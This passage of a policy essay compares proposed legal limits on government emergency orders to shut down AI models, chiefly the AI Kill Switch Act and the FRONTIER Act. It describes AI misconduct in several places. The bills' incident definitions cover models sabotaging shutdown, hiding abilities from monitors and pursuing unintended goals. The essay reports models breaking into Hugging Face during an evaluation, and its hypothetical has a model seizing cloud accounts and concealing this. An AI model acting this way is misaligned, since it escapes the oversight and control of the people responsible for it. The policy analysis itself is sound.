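Naming the decision-maker makes it harder for influential people with no formal role to take over the decision, and for officials to blame one another later. Requiring another official's consent is a stronger limit. Requiring only consultation is much weaker, because the decision-maker can ignore the advice.

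Requiring officials to notify the legislature prevents them from using the power in secret, if the law sets a deadline and makes them submit their reasons with the order. Publication also informs the public and lets rival companies see whether officials treat them alike.

Fast court review prevents an unfounded order from lasting. Speed matters because a company that loses its main product for two months may go bankrupt before it wins its case. A judge could also review the order before it takes effect, which protects the company better, but the delay could be dangerous if a model is spreading by the hour.

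A sunset clause can end a particular order, the power itself, or both. It is a weak limit if whoever uses the power can also renew it, as the Iran emergency of 1979 shows.

Compensation gives officials a reason to keep closures short, and gives owners less reason to hide a suspicious model.

The last limit is on how an agency uses the data it collects. To contain a model, the agency may need the model's weights, the developer's security logs and some users' conversations. A ban on other uses would stop it from keeping this material for prosecutions, espionage or building its own models.

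With all nine limits, the invented sentence becomes a paragraph:

> If a model has copied itself to machines outside its developer's control, the minister may order the operator of an affected data centre to stop that model, using the least disruptive method that would work. The minister must send Parliament the order and the reasons for it within a day and publish both within a week. A judge may cancel the order at any time. The order ends after 14 days unless Parliament extends it. If the alarm was false, the government pays for the idle machines. Officials may use the information they obtain only to contain the model, and must then delete that information.

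The minister has to decide only whether the trigger has been met and which measure to use before acting. The other limits apply after the model has stopped, so the limits as a whole would hardly slow the first response.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best-known design for ending emergency powers comes from Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, who set it out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Ackerman expected more terrorist attacks after September 11, and expected the public to demand drastic measures after each one. The proposal lets a president act at once but makes it steadily harder to continue:

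- The president may declare an emergency alone for a week or two, which gives Congress time to meet.
- A simple majority in Congress may then extend it for two months.
- The next two months require 60 percent of the votes.
- The two months after that require 70 percent.
- Every later extension also lasts two months and requires 80 percent.

An emergency would therefore reach the 80 percent stage after about six and a half months. From then on, 21 of the 100 senators or 88 of the 435 House members could end it. A president who knows this has to keep the opposition's trust from the beginning. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators would not depend on the president's friends for information.

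Under the present arrangement, President Trump's veto kept the 2019 border emergency in force although 59 senators had voted to end it. Ackerman's rule would instead have required a majority vote to keep it, and only 41 senators had voted against ending it.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a simple majority the first time and by 60 percent after that, for at most three months at a time. But strict limits on one power achieve little if officials can use a looser one for the same purpose. When the coronavirus arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister renew it every month without a vote in the Assembly. It lasted two years.

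Other lawyers objected to Ackerman's idea. David Cole thought it relied too much on politicians and too little on judges. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge opposed any separate legal regime for emergencies. Frightened legislators may also reach 80 percent easily, at least at first; the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. Later, a small minority could demand unrelated favours in return for its votes. If Congress put the rule in a statute, a later Congress could repeal it by a simple majority.

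The rule's main weakness for AI is that it starts slowly. Congress might have voted once on the June 2026 export controls, which lasted 18 days, and would never have voted on a closure that lasted an afternoon. The rule works much better in a long emergency, when nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone. After seven months, officials would have to persuade four-fifths of Congress that the search still justified special powers. If the danger were permanent, Congress could address it with an ordinary law.

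### Two bills compared

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It covers companies that sell access to AI systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and report incidents within 15 days.

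If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, he or she could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

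The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is mostly about audits and transparency. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a "big stick attached", because it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

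The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before that order, the developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order requires a written finding and the facts that support it. Both kinds of order must state what the developer has to do and what would end the order.

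| Limit | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has already happened; most kinds have no minimum harm | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Narrowest measure | Order must be "proportionate" | Order may cover only some users or uses; Secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed |
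| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary |
| Notice to Congress | A report, with no deadline | A copy of the order within 3 days; reports twice a year |
| Court review | Available at once, with no deadline for a ruling | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims; then fast |
| End of the order | No date | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewable on a new finding |
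| End of the power | No date | No date |
| Compensation | None | None |
| Publication | Not required | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order |
| Ban on other uses of data | None | None in the section on emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act also has a limit that the Kill Switch Act lacks. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act's emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which federal officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The text explicitly covers the president and makes any order that bypasses the section unenforceable. This only partly addresses the South African problem, because officials who said they were acting for another reason, such as controlling exports or protecting military supplies, could argue that the clause did not apply to them.

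The FRONTIER Act sets stricter limits on almost every point, but a developer could get to court sooner under the Kill Switch Act. Under FRONTIER, no judge could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the provisional order but would not have to publish it. An order like the one of June 12, which was lifted after 18 days, could therefore begin and end without the public seeing its text or a court ruling on whether it was justified.

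Both bills leave the decision to a single cabinet member. Neither gives anyone else a veto or requires Congress to vote at any stage. By contrast, British ministers who used the Civil Contingencies Act would need Parliament's approval within seven days of presenting their regulations.

### Does the Kill Switch Act's trigger fit the incident behind it?

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presented the shutdown power as one over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The definition of a covered incident is considerably broader. It includes four kinds of event:

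- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring system;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant that deletes a test file and omits this from its log would arguably qualify. The only limit on the Secretary's power to shut the model down would then be the duty to act proportionately, and the bill gives no guidance on what response to a harmless incident is proportionate.

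The same definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were taking part in what OpenAI called an "internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the bill had been law, OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion covered the break-in. A government lawyer could answer that the test ended when the models left the test environment. The bill does require red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, but it does not require the same of "other structured testing".

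One of those models was also unreleased. The revenue test counts money that a company earned "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, no new model would pass the test in its first year, when a surprise is most likely. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from large AI systems in general, and a few extra words would make that clear.

The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems by covering a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. But its trigger relies on a prediction that risk is "impending", so a Secretary can be wrong without anyone being able to prove it. The written finding helps because a judge can at least ask whether the stated facts support the prediction.

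### The other proposals

Congress moved towards stronger AI bills during the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious bills that existed by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

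The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, in their view. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt in an emergency. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise due process and a "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger".

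The timetable could undermine that promise. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would begin almost immediately but most of the other measures only after 18 months, which they worry is too slow for safety. The delay also raises a concern about abuse, because during those months the Secretary could halt models before most of the new system for testing them existed.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, so officials could often block a release by withholding approval. A licensing system needs different limits from an emergency power, such as a deadline for decisions and a right to a hearing. The third bill, a revised FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced it without Obernolte, though the two are still talking.

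Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026) in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. This requirement is the strongest protection against a careless or vindictive official in any of the proposals, but the draft also drew the angriest reaction from safety advocates. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

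The dispute shows how much it matters whether a judge reviews a block before or after it takes effect. Requiring approval in advance can prevent an unjustified block, but it also delays justified ones. A few days' delay does little harm when officials want to block the release of a new model, as long as the developer has to hold the release until the judge rules. If a model is already spreading, the same delay could do great harm. A law could therefore require a judge's approval before officials block a release, but let them stop a runaway model first and have a judge review the decision soon after.

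California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations on November 18 that include safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups the recommendations with the federal proposals as emergency shutdown plans whose triggers nobody has defined. Legislators would still have to turn them into a bill and decide whether a developer must stop its model before a judge has reviewed the order. That choice would affect people far outside California, because many of the largest developers are headquartered there and could rarely switch off a model in just one state.

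The British government has no bill of this kind. A London think tank called for new emergency powers over AI in 2025, as TIME reported, but the government refused to create them in September 2026. Ministers would therefore have to rely on their general emergency powers, which have better limits than most American proposals but no provisions specific to AI.

The Kill Switch Act has the least time left. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, will chair the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, before newly elected members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress has not passed the bill by then, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu's chances should then improve, because Democrats will control Congress.

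### What critics say, and what sponsors answer

In their October essay for Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier write that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off and when. Each bill is clear enough about who decides, but the bills choose different people, so a developer could receive contradictory orders if Congress passed one bill and California another. The Kill Switch Act is vaguer about what must stop. An order to shut down a model might or might not cover older versions, or copies that a customer runs on rented machines. The FRONTIER Act is much more precise about the trigger, which determines when the switch may be used.

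Some opponents see the bills as a power grab. The best evidence for this in the Kill Switch Act is a clause that requires Homeland Security to rewrite the definitions of the companies and systems the Act covers within 90 days, and again every year. An official could therefore lower the $500 million and $100 million thresholds that Congress would set. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could only release companies from the law. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors could easily copy this limit.

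Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or merely of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions, provided the order was proportionate to the incident. Only the company could challenge an order, so a journalist or political group that depended on the model would need the company to appeal on their behalf.

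Lieu answers complaints about excessive power by saying that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that companies can switch off their own systems. The June order helps the sponsors' case because it showed that officials will act even without a suitable law. Even a poor process written by Congress might be better than a private letter with a 90-minute deadline.

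Security specialists worry that attackers would look for the shutdown switch. The bill only loosely resembles the Clipper Chip, to which CyberScoop compared it, because the company would operate the switch and the government would not hold a key. Large developers can already cut off their users, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The greater danger may be that someone impersonates the Secretary and tricks a company into shutting down a service that hospitals use. The bill does not require officials to prove who they are, so a plan would have to include a number the company can call to verify an order. The bill also does not require anyone to practise a shutdown.

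Developers of open models fear an order they cannot obey, because they have no control over copies that people have downloaded. Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes "closed-weight models", which run only on machines their developers own or rent, as the ones already hacking other companies. The bill exempts anyone who provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and mainly covers companies that offer models as a service. But when officials rewrite the bill's definitions, they must consider how a developer releases its weights. A future Secretary could use that instruction to protect open developers or to include them.

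An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them to get around it. Anyone else who had downloaded the model could keep using it. This is fair to those users, but it means the order would not stop an open model that had become dangerous.

### One order, day by day

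Suppose hospitals rely on a widely used model to schedule operations. One Monday it starts taking over other companies' cloud accounts and hiding this from its developer's monitors. Officials fear that it will reach power companies next, and the Secretary responsible orders the developer to switch it off for everyone, without warning. The next day, the developer asks for a review. On day 10, it proves that a faulty update caused the behaviour and that it has fixed the fault. But the Secretary has quarrelled with the company before and does not want to lift the order.

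Of the two detailed texts, the July FRONTIER Act has the most limits and the Kill Switch Act the fewest.

| Day | Under the AI Kill Switch Act | Under the FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer stops the model, saves its weights and records, and tells users | The developer stops the model; the Secretary explains in writing why there was no warning and what would end the order |
| 1 | The developer asks the Secretary to reconsider, and can also go to court | The developer asks for a hearing, but cannot yet challenge the order's basis in court |
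| 3 | Congress may not have heard anything | Four committees of Congress have the order |
| 6 | The Secretary has not replied, which counts as a refusal | The developer is waiting for its hearing |
| 10 | The developer fixes the fault; the bill does not require the Secretary to lift the order | The developer fixes the fault and applies to have the order lifted |
| 24 | The order continues | The Secretary must have answered in writing by now |
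| 31 | The order continues | The Secretary must have decided the hearing, after showing adequate evidence for the order |
| 38 | The order continues | The order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final one, which a court can review |
| 60 | The developer's last chance to go to court passes | A final order is still in force, if the Secretary issued one |
| 128 | The order continues | A final order issued on day 38 lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

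The outcomes under the two bills differ only because this Secretary is stubborn. An honest Secretary would produce much the same result under either bill, with the model off within hours and back soon after day 10.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer's best chance is to go to court immediately. It would have trouble showing that no incident had occurred, so it would have to argue that a shutdown for everyone was disproportionate. The court could take months to decide. If the developer spent those months negotiating instead, as Anthropic did in June, it would lose its right to this review after day 60, and the order would have no end date.

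The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to defend the order repeatedly. By day 38, the Secretary would have to sign and publish a finding that a repaired model still threatened dozens of lives or a billion dollars of property. Few officials would want to do that, and a judge could strike down the finding as arbitrary. But by then the developer would have lost more than five weeks of sales, hospitals would have found another supplier, and neither would be owed compensation.

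The Secretary appoints the person who runs the hearing and makes the decision. The hearing can also delay court review, because there can be no final order to review while it is pending. A developer that skipped the hearing might reach a judge as early as about day 11, but only if the Secretary issued a final order that soon.

Two additions to the FRONTIER Act would deal with most of this. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within, say, a week, while the order stays in force. It could also adopt the first step of Ackerman's rule, so that the order would lapse after 14 days unless both houses voted to extend it, and by then members would have heard from the hospitals in their districts.

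### Problems that drafting cannot solve

Every limit in these bills depends on somebody enforcing it. The FRONTIER Act would make an improper order unenforceable, but a developer would have to sue to prove the order was improper. Large developers want government contracts, export licences and early notice of new rules, so many will prefer to comply and negotiate. A developer that wilfully disobeyed an order could face fines of $10 million a day, and its staff could face up to ten years in prison, but neither bill punishes an official who issues an order in bad faith.

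An executive can also avoid the new law by making requests instead of giving orders. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, while Congress is still debating whether to require them. A company will usually treat a "request" from officials who can ban its exports as an instruction, and once it agrees, courts have little to review.

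Emergency powers can fail even when officials act in good faith. The Secretary may have an hour to decide whether a model is escaping or malfunctioning, and requiring written reasons would not improve the evidence. An order also has no effect on a model that nobody controls. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, which runs a modified model on rented machines, would probably be too small to fall under the Kill Switch Act and would not normally count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. Both bills are designed for emergencies in which a large, identifiable company can still shut the model down. These are the easiest emergencies to stop and the ones in which officials have the most power to misuse.
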